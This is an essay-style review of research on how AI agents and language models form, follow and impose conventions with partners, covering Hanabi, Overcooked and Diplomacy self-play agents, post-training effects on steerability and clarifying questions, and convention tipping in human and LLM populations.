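The table also includes Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen with two pots, where cross-play misses a problem. People and self-play agents got in each other's way there in Carroll and colleagues' trial, but separately trained agents have no trouble with one another, perhaps because they all learn the same habit.

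### When the partner has to be understood

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which cooks do need to understand each other. Each cook sees only a small area. The game draws a recipe at random, and the cook who can see it is not the one who needs it. A dish made to the wrong recipe can cost points, so a team may finish below zero. The kitchens come in three types, each in a simpler and a harder version:

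- **Demo Cook:** one cook can show the recipe only by starting to make it, and the other has to take the hint.
- **Grounded Coordination:** a cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a cost. This is Cat and Dog turned into a longer game.
- **Test-Time Protocol:** there is no button, but both cooks find out when a delivery was right, so they can work out a code as they go.

The average scores for ten agents were:

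| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |

Varied starts help a good deal in the simple Demo Cook kitchen and much less elsewhere. In recordings of the games, the agents used private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter to stand for a recipe. When paired with a stranger, some agents stopped moving and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

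The Test-Time Protocol kitchens give the clearest evidence of brittleness in the strict sense. Unlike in a single round of Cat and Dog, the agents learn after each delivery whether they understood each other, and their networks include a memory that could use this information. A pair of people would probably try another interpretation after a few wrong dishes. An average of −81 means that the agents mostly did not, and their training had given them no reason to.

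### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play Hanabi by one self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

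The size of the drop depends heavily on how the agents are trained. Chirra and colleagues report a smaller drop for a standard self-play learner, from 24.53 to 15.63. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that cross-play scores depend strongly on how much the algorithm rewards an agent for keeping its choices random while it learns. When this reward was set high, the learner in Chirra and colleagues' tests scored 24.43 in cross-play, almost the same as when it played with itself.

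Those agents still did badly with partners that play like people. The standard learner scored 13.60 with bots trained on records of human games, and the high-randomness version scored 11.64. Both scored about 4 with a bot that follows a written set of conventions used by human players.

Hu and colleagues saw the same thing with people. In a small trial, they asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two bots. The self-play bot, chosen for its compatibility, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended with the team losing all its lives. Those teams kept their points, although the usual rules would have given them zero. The other bot, whose training had discouraged arbitrary uses of colour, averaged 15.75 with people and lost all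 its lives in 45% of games. It did better than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but nobody gets far without help, because one player's army often needs another's support to take a territory. In the version researchers use most, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

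Support counts only if it exactly matches the order it is meant to help. Two allies may do equally well no matter which one attacks and which one supports, but both must follow the same plan. The game therefore contains many coordination problems like the choice between a and b.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for this game by self-play, without human data. They also trained a DORA agent for a two-player version with the same map and rules, in which France fights Austria and neither has an ally. That agent beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

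The seven-player agent did far less well among strangers. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. The results for one agent among six copies of another were:

| One agent | Among six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second DORA from a separate run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | the first DORA | 3.2% |

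Whichever agent was alone did badly, even when the two differed only in the random starting point of their training. This is what we would expect if each training run had settled on its own conventions. The comparison with the two-player game also supports this explanation, because the method and the rules of movement were the same and the main addition was the need for allies.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later put DORA into a tournament with people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Over 50 games DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent called Diplodocus scored 27% and came first. It too had learned by self-play, but in choosing its moves it maximised

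expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance is measured from a program that imitates people, and a larger λ keeps the agent closer to that program.

DORA's score with people was mediocre rather than disastrous, and an average player's score falls within its 3-point margin of error. Diplomacy is also partly competitive, so a lone agent may score badly because its neighbours are stronger or because it cannot find allies. The evidence for private conventions is therefore less direct than in Hanabi, where all the players share a goal.

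### What the comparison with alignment needs

A defender of narrow training can reply that nobody had aligned these agents with anyone. They learned only with copies of themselves, so their failures show the harm of training without other partners. Aligning a model is nearly the opposite, because developers train it on examples and judgements from people.

Much of the evidence supports this reply. Carroll and colleagues' best agent finished its training with a single imitator of human play, and it became a better partner for people even though this training was also narrow. Diplodocus did best of all while being held close to human habits. In both cases, whose conventions the agent learned seems to have mattered more than how many it learned.

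But the process that leads from 51% to 99% can also happen when the partner isn't a copy of the agent. It needs only a reward that favours one of several equally good ways of acting, and training that never presents the others. An agent that learned to drive only among people who keep left would still be dangerous in France. Training with people changes how many future partners will share the agent's habits, but it gives little indication of how the agent will treat those who don't.

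The results from games carry over to alignment only if three conditions hold. First, the training must be narrow tuning. If it only removes behaviour that is bad for everyone, such as insulting people, no useful convention is lost. Second, the people who supply the examples and judgements must be more alike in their conventions than the people who will use the model. Third, users must be unable or unwilling to adapt to the model. Some people in the Overcooked trial did adapt, by learning to stay out of the agent's way.

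The most doubtful requirement is about what the agent knew before training. Game agents usually start from nothing, so they have no other conventions to lose. A language model has already learned from text by a great many people, so the comparison holds only if later training weakens its ability to use what it learned. Something like this can happen in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) also trained an agent that first imitated people and then improved by plain self-play. Its moves drifted from human play during self-play, and in a mixed field of AI agents it scored 15%, against 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus.

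Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, asking for the best score with either a copy of the program or an unknown partner. When asked for the best score with a copy, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The models' broad knowledge did not keep private codes out of their programs when the goal rewarded such codes. The same models wrote far more compatible programs when asked to, so the narrowness was in the programs and the models had not lost any ability.

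A person can also tell a language model which convention to follow, which was impossible with the agents in these games. When a Hanabi agent fails with a stranger, nobody has been able to explain to it what the stranger's hints mean. To show the same brittleness in an aligned language model, researchers would have to find that it keeps to its own convention after a user has plainly explained a different one.

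## The case that post-training narrows language models

Dierking and colleagues found something close to this in October 2026. They trained language models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, then explicitly told them to take the other side. By the end of training, one model hardly ever did so on multiple-choice questions.

### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

Developers often post-train a language model by rewarding the responses that people prefer. To stop the model drifting too far from what it learned from text, they usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

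average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the base model).

The base model is the model before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the responses the model now gives. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent that stayed close to human play, was trained with an objective of the same form.

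At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This requires log(new probability ÷ old probability) to equal β × reward plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The ideal result of training is therefore

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

Suppose that a model can answer a question from two perspectives, and that answers from the first earn 0.2 more reward. Training multiplies the odds of the first perspective by exp(0.2 × β):

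| β | Odds multiplied by | Favoured perspective, if it starts at 50% | Favoured perspective, if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 86% |
| 50 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The difference in reward is the same in every row. If the penalty is weak enough, a slight preference makes the model take one perspective almost every time, even if the base model seldom took it.

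In this kind of reward training the reward is fixed, whereas in self-play each copy's reward depended on what the other copy did, so a 51% majority grew by itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, however weak the KL penalty. The training therefore needs some preference to amplify, but a slight majority among the people who judge the responses can supply one.

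The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a model could in principle take one side when a question is neutral and still take the other on request. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on another. The formula explains why defaults become uniform, but only experiments can show whether models also become harder to steer.

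### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval in their experiments, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The six dimensions come from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: acceptance of authority, individualism or collectivism, tolerance of uncertainty, achievement or care, long-term or short-term thinking, and indulgence or restraint.

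The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model to choose one end and another copy to choose the opposite end, for a total of twelve runs per model. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

To measure steerability, they stated one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it, even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both ends of the dimension, so a model that ignored instructions would score zero.

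Llama-3.1 started at 88%, dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps, and finished at 0.9%. After training, it chose the trained side on nearly every test question when given a neutral prompt. The other two models also became harder to steer.

The loss of steerability carried over to topics that the training had left out. On questions about work and family, Llama-3.1's steerability ended at about 1%. The model had apparently learned a general preference for, say, individualism, not just answers to particular questions.

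The researchers also tried two preference-based methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then optimises the penalised reward above. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to the preferences directly. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default became nearly uniform at every β they tested, but its steerability stayed above 80% when β was 0.5 and fell below 25% when β was 20. A model can therefore have a nearly uniform default and remain steerable, and the loss of steerability may come from continuing to optimise after the default has changed.

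Nor do the people who supply the preferences have to be unanimous. In the RLHF runs on Llama-3.1, Dierking and colleagues imitated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the model took the favoured side by default on this share of test questions:

| Preferences for the two sides | Default answers on the favoured side |
|---|---|
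| 100 to 0 | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 70% |

A three-to-one majority had the same effect as unanimity because the reward model learned to score the majority's side higher on most questions. A minority of one quarter is large if the assistant will serve its members.

The multiple-choice results probably exaggerate what a user would notice in conversation. The researchers removed the answer options, asked Llama-3.1 to respond in its own words, and had another language model rate each response from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neutrality and 7 meant full agreement with the requested side. When they asked for the side opposed to training, the rating fell from about 6.3 to 5.1. The fine-tuned models could still argue for positions they would almost never select in a multiple-choice question. The damage may have been worst on multiple-choice questions because all the training had used them.

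Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided to isolate its effect, and do not present it as representative of deployed models. Developers train on many goals at once, including following instructions. The experiment shows that narrow tuning can destroy steerability, but does not measure how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, but all twelve Llama-3.1 runs show the same decline, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

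### Failing to recognise or failing to follow

A model told to take the other side may fail because it cannot tell which answer belongs to that side, or because it can tell but gives its trained answer anyway. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same questions and descriptions of each side, and asked only which answer expressed the side described. If a model passes this test but still does not take the side it is told to, its problem is following the instruction, whereas a model that fails both may not know what the instruction requires.

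Most of the failures were of the second kind. Recognition fell along with steerability, and a model that failed to recognise the two sides of a question could rarely be steered on it.

The researchers then took the fully trained Llama-3.1 models and trained them further on recognition questions alone, with no instructions to take either side. Steerability returned after a small number of updates:

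| Llama-3.1, test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

(The first default figure is 50% because the researchers averaged runs towards opposite sides.)

Such a brief repair suggests that the model had kept most of its knowledge of the other side but lost the ability to use it. It also means that, at least in this setting, a developer can give a model a predictable default and still steer it well. Some models kept their default less reliably than others. The one trained towards short-term thinking, for example, kept it on only 35% of questions.

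Whether poor recognition causes poor steerability is less certain. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. Another reason for doubt comes from a second experiment, which used questions from Pew opinion surveys and took as its two sides the majority views of groups such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training on these questions made the model harder to steer, reducing steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%.

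Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent a uniform default. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, and training adds a second penalty, weighted by 1/η, for departing from that mix. In the earlier example, with an even target mix and η = 5, the favoured perspective reaches 69% at β = 20 instead of 98%, and never passes 73% at any β. In early tests on two pairs of dimensions, the method moved the defaults closer to their targets.

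This suits questions of opinion better than conventions. If a model puts the day first in half of its dates and the month first in the other half, readers can't rely on any of them. For conventions, a single default that the model can depart from is better.

### What has happened to released models

Released models also have narrower defaults than their base models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two finished versions, Think and Instruct, kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity.

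Think lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. The training data can therefore matter more than whether the training uses rewards. Losing some of the variety also did users no harm, because it consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop came from less variety among correct programs.

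Karouzos and colleagues measured defaults but did not test steerability. The best evidence on steerability in released models comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples may elicit a skill the model already has, as when two translated sentences show that the task is to translate a third. They may also give the model new information that should override its prior expectations, as when someone's earlier survey answers help predict that person's next one.

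Learning a partner's convention is a task of the second kind. Suppose a user writes that a party is on 3/4. If the user has explained that the day comes first, the model only has to follow a stated rule. Dierking and colleagues tested roughly this case. If the user has only mentioned Christmas as 25/12, the model has to infer the rule. People do this constantly in the tangram games, where directors and matchers hardly ever announce what a name will mean. A model could follow stated rules well and still be bad at inferring unstated ones.

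Sorensen and colleagues compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. On tasks that required the models to override their expectations, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning teaches. On eight sets of ordinary skill tests, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2, so instruction tuning had not made the models worse at using examples in general.

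The drops in accuracy were often small. One task was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 earlier answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, Qwen's from 41.1% to 40.6%, and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. These drops are far smaller than the near-total loss under one-sided training.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem. On the same task, the average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points before instruction tuning to 22 after. An error of that size could matter in Cat and Dog, where Alice should rely on the light only if the chance that Bob shares her code is above 75%. If she believes the chance is 80% when it is really 58%, she will signal and earn 1.6 points on average, instead of the 5 she would have earned by removing the barrier. Overconfidence also gives a model less reason to ask for clarification.

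Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or that developers train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. They tested neither explanation. The released versions differ from their base models in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training caused the decline.

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, uses more than 90 tasks whose answers vary, such as the opinions of different people or draws from different random processes. They train a base model on some of the tasks and keep the rest for testing. Each training sequence usually starts with a description of the task, followed by several examples in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from what came before. When it has only the description, it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers.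 It has to narrow them down as it learns about the particular person or process from the examples, as a good partner does in the tangram game.

The tuned models assigned better probabilities than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on tasks from data sources not used in training, though accuracy usually stayed about the same. The method also worked on models that had already been instruction-tuned. Their prediction error started at 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models and fell to 1.08 times after the same training, so the earlier narrowing was largely reversible, as it was with recognition training.

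The standard version has a cost, since it replaces ordinary instruction tuning. Its models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general skill tests, and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. (Other researchers have post-trained models specifically to form conventions with a partner.)

Post-training can also make models rely more on what a prompt contains. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports that DPO raised five models' use of information in the prompt almost to the maximum when the training pairs favoured answers based on that information. The same method made GPT-4.1 mini hard to steer when the pairs favoured one side of a value. Since DPO can have either effect, the objection to narrow tuning should be about what the training rewards.

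### Asking and checking

A steerable model still has to find out which convention its partner is using. People often do this by asking, as matchers did in the tangram game. A model that rarely asks can keep misunderstanding someone whose convention it would have followed had it known.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave early evidence that preference training discourages such questions. They took human conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message wherever the supporter, teacher or fundraiser had spoken. They counted three ways of building shared understanding: asking what someone meant, asking for more detail, and acknowledging what someone had said. GPT-3.5 used them 77.5% less often than people did.

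To look for the cause, the researchers trained another model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points in each of two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made no clear difference. In the second, DPO, the longer they trained the model, the less the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched a person's, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. These correlations don't measure frequency, and the final model acknowledged people more often than before. But in a separate set of Llama models, preference training also made questions and acknowledgements less frequent.

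A likely reason is that questions appeared in 18.4% of the rejected responses in the training data but only 13.8% of the preferred ones. Someone comparing two replies to a single message may well choose the one that answers immediately, even if a question would have led to a better answer later. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more did not solve the problem. It then asked for more detail in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters, and its timing hardly improved.

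Those models are old, but a follow-up found similar behaviour in later ones. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with AI assistants. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the assistants in 2%. Part of that gap may come from the assistant's role, because people playing the assistant in another set of conversations also clarified in only 2% of turns. The role explains less of the gap in follow-up questions, because users asked about 16 times as many as the AI assistants but only 1.7 times as many as the people playing the assistant.

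The researchers also built a test from users' opening requests, some clear and others too vague to answer well. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, correctly went ahead on 96% of the clear requests but asked a suitable question on only about 2% of the vague ones. The researchers then trained a program to predict which requests would cause trouble, and used it to decide when to tell Llama-3.1 8B to ask a question. This raised the model's overall score to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the models without this help. The models could therefore ask questions but seldom did so by default.

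Accounts from late 2026 disagree about how far this has changed. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says clarifying questions are still rare in practice, while *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly ask them. Training can encourage the habit. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) rewarded models for stopping to ask when a problem lacked necessary information, and the models did no worse on complete problems.

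More questions do not always lead to better cooperation. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received from the assistant broke a stated requirement, such as a budget limit. People who had been asked questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

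## The case for a fixed and predictable partner

An agent that never asks about its partner's conventions and never changes its own can still be a good partner if people can learn its habits. A computer keyboard does not adapt to its typist, and a layout that kept shifting to suit the typist would be very hard to learn. People learn a partner's habits fairly quickly, as the merged groups in Weber and Camerer's experiment did. If the agent adapts too, both sides may keep switching without ever matching, which is a reason to leave the adapting to the person.

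This case is stronger when an agent has many copies. In the "climber" example, Ana learned little about the next stranger from her success with Ben, because people differ. But copies of one agent have the same habits, so someone who has learned to work with one copy knows what to expect from the others and doesn't have to start again with each new partner.

### How long the partnership has to last

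Cat and Dog gives a rough idea of when a fixed code pays. Suppose Alice is an agent that always uses the same light code, and Bob is a person who is equally likely to start with her code or its opposite. They play n rounds and see their score after each. If the codes match, they earn 10n. If the codes clash, they lose 10 a round for the k rounds it takes Bob to work out what is wrong, and gain 10 a round after that:

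−10k + 10(n − k) = 10n − 20k.

The average of the two cases is 10n − 10k. A cautious agent that removes the barrier every time earns 5n. The fixed code is therefore better when the partnership lasts more than twice as long as Bob takes to learn (n > 2k).

| Average points per round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code, Bob learns after 1 mistake | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9.5 |
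| Fixed code, Bob learns after 3 mistakes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Fixed code, Bob never learns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A fixed agent does well here because its code is simple enough for Bob to work out from a few mistakes. The self-play agents in Hanabi were fixed too, but a player who sees one of their odd hints has little chance of guessing the rule behind it.

### A readable partner and a cleverer one

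Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), compared two agents as partners for people. SmartBot follows handwritten rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play is a learned agent, built by the same method as the better of the two bots that Hu and colleagues tested with members of a board game club. That method is meant for unfamiliar partners. Two copies of the agent play together in training, and the method randomly relabels the colours for one of them, so that a code tied to a particular colour stops working.

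After a practice game, 29 people each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but a trial of this size could miss a modest difference.

People felt very differently about the two agents. When asked to compare them at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also found it more reliable, which was the researchers' measure of predictability. They judged it the better player too, though the scores did not support this. They disagreed only about which agent took more mental effort, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

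Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far more with Other-Play. Three players reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with Other-Play. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three chose the strongest preference for SmartBot that the scale allowed.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge is useless with a partner they can't read. Scores also rose between the first set of games and the second, which the researchers take as a sign that people were adapting. Some of that gain must have come from general practice, because the agent changed between the sets.

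This trial is better evidence for predictable partners than for fixed ones. Neither agent learned about its partner during the games, so the trial compared two fixed agents, one more predictable than the other. SmartBot's habits also came partly from human players. People may have liked it because they already knew its conventions, which would support shared conventions rather than fixed ones.

In a larger trial, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two agents from a set that included SmartBot and Other-Play. This time, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings for teamwork. Novices had also rated them alike in the first trial, so a less experienced group of players could explain the change.

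People gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, the method that made Alice remove the barrier in Cat and Dog. A stranger can follow the basic version's moves without learning a code. These agents did better than the rule-based ones, so people do not object to learned agents as such.

People did not want a partner that was predictable in the sense of repetitive. Agents with a more varied mix of moves got somewhat higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30, excluding a bot that moved at random). The team's score predicted the ratings less well (0.20). Obvious blunders did harm. In 43% of the card plays that players marked as questionable, the agent had enough information to know that the card would not fit. Siu and colleagues expect people to value repetition more in other work, such as manufacturing.

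### A partner that people understand but dislike

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether people mind a partner that ignores them. In their game, a person and an agent move around a circular field to intercept targets worth up to 15 points each. A target disappears once either of them reaches it, and all points count towards a team score. The person clicks on a target and the game steers them towards it, so the skill lies in choosing targets and staying out of each other's way. The field held at most 5 targets in one condition and 15 in the other.

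The researchers built five agents on the same planning program, which looks up to three targets ahead. Each of 287 people played a round with each of two agents, said which they preferred, and then did the same in the other condition. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which people chose the agent:

| Agent | What it does | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
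| Ignorant | Takes the best targets, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also keeps to the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing its next target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

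The Ignorant agent scored more points than any other agent, and its human partners scored the fewest. With few targets, its teams had the highest combined score, just ahead of Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but by too little to count as a difference. People rejected the Ignorant agent about four times out of five, even though its teams scored as well as any other agent's.

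People gave all five agents similar ratings when asked whether they understood the agent's intentions, so their dislike of this one did not come from finding it hard to understand. Their choices depended much more on how equal the two players' scores were than on how high either score was. When there were few targets, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. One person praised an agent that "didn't try to fight for them".

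These results count against the simplest version of the view, in which being steady and easy to read is enough. They are compatible with a better version, in which the developer fixes the agent's rules but makes giving way one of them. Omit, for example, always leaves the person's target alone and learns nothing about the individual. People also played only one round with each agent, so Mayer and colleagues measured first impressions. With more practice, people might learn to plan around the Ignorant agent, although it would still take the best targets.

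### How a partner that never yields can move a group

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has one partner at a time. When many people interact with the same fixed partner, those who adapt to it also change the behavior that everyone else encounters.

Centola, Becker and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their partner's choice, and nobody asked them to agree as a group, but every group soon settled on one name.

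The researchers then planted a committed minority who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), they were computer bots. In the five groups where bots made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more bot than the one that failed.

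A simple rule can produce such a jump. Centola and colleagues assume that people remember roughly their last dozen partners and use the name that would have matched most of them, and this predicted 80% of the choices people made. Let c be the committed share of a very large group, and x the share of the other members who have switched. The chance that a random partner uses the new name is

p = c + (1 − c)x.

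The next value of x is the chance that the new name wins a majority among 12 such partners, with a coin toss for ties. If everyone starts with the old name, the share of the other members who use the new one grows as follows each time people's memories are completely renewed:

| Committed minority | After 1 renewal | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
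| 25% | 3% | 9% | 15% | 100% |

With 21%, a few people happen to meet the new name often enough to switch, but they are too few to persuade many others. With 25%, each group of converts makes the next one larger, so the change is slow at first and then very fast.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal, and in their model longer memories raise it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work in which it also depends on how groups meet. The participants had no attachment to the names, whereas people often care about their own customs.

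A widely used AI model could act as a committed minority without anyone planning it, because its copies have the same default convention. It would need to take part in a large enough share of the exchanges where the convention matters, and to keep its own convention when partners use another.

### Groups of language models

Language models can also form and abandon conventions among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a similar game. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider group. The researchers tried four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every population settled on a single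 letter, and three of the models did so in about 15 rounds.

Llama 3.1 agents adapted readily when they had only two letters to choose from, Q and M. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, and switched 97% of the time after a mismatch. Even so, the group developed a bias toward M that its members lacked at the start. An agent with no history chose M 51% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. By the third interaction the figure was 56%, because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. More agents then encountered M, which made it more likely to become the group's convention.

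This bias affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the minority's letter was the favoured one. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any of these agents.

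Critics objected that the models might be repeating naming experiments in their training data. According to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the groups developed preferences that single agents did not have. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve other models and found that much of the agreement came from a shared preference for certain names. When each agent saw the names in its own shuffled order, seven of eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. A committed minority of 20% to 40% overturned the convention in most of the models tested for this, but in some, no minority of up to 40% was enough.

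Group size also affects which convention models settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how collective preferences change as populations grow. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), they found that above a certain size, which ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. A developer who tests only one or a few copies of a model may therefore not discover which convention a large number of them will favour. None of these experiments included people, so they do not show how far such a preference would spread to users.

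### Who does the adapting

The average in the Cat and Dog example doesn't show how unequally the losses are distributed. A Bob who already shares Alice's code earns 10 from the first round without having to learn anything, while a Bob with the opposite code ends up 20k points behind him. If most users share the agent's convention, the average looks good even though the minority who don't share it bear the entire loss. The developers are also likely to have known least about that minority's conventions.

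People already do much of the adapting. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works. In 23 of them nobody adapted, because the designs had only one encounter. Among the rest, people adapted to the AI in 12 and the AI adapted to people in 8. The review also warns that repeated exposure to an AI's advice can erode the particular knowledge that made a person useful alongside it.

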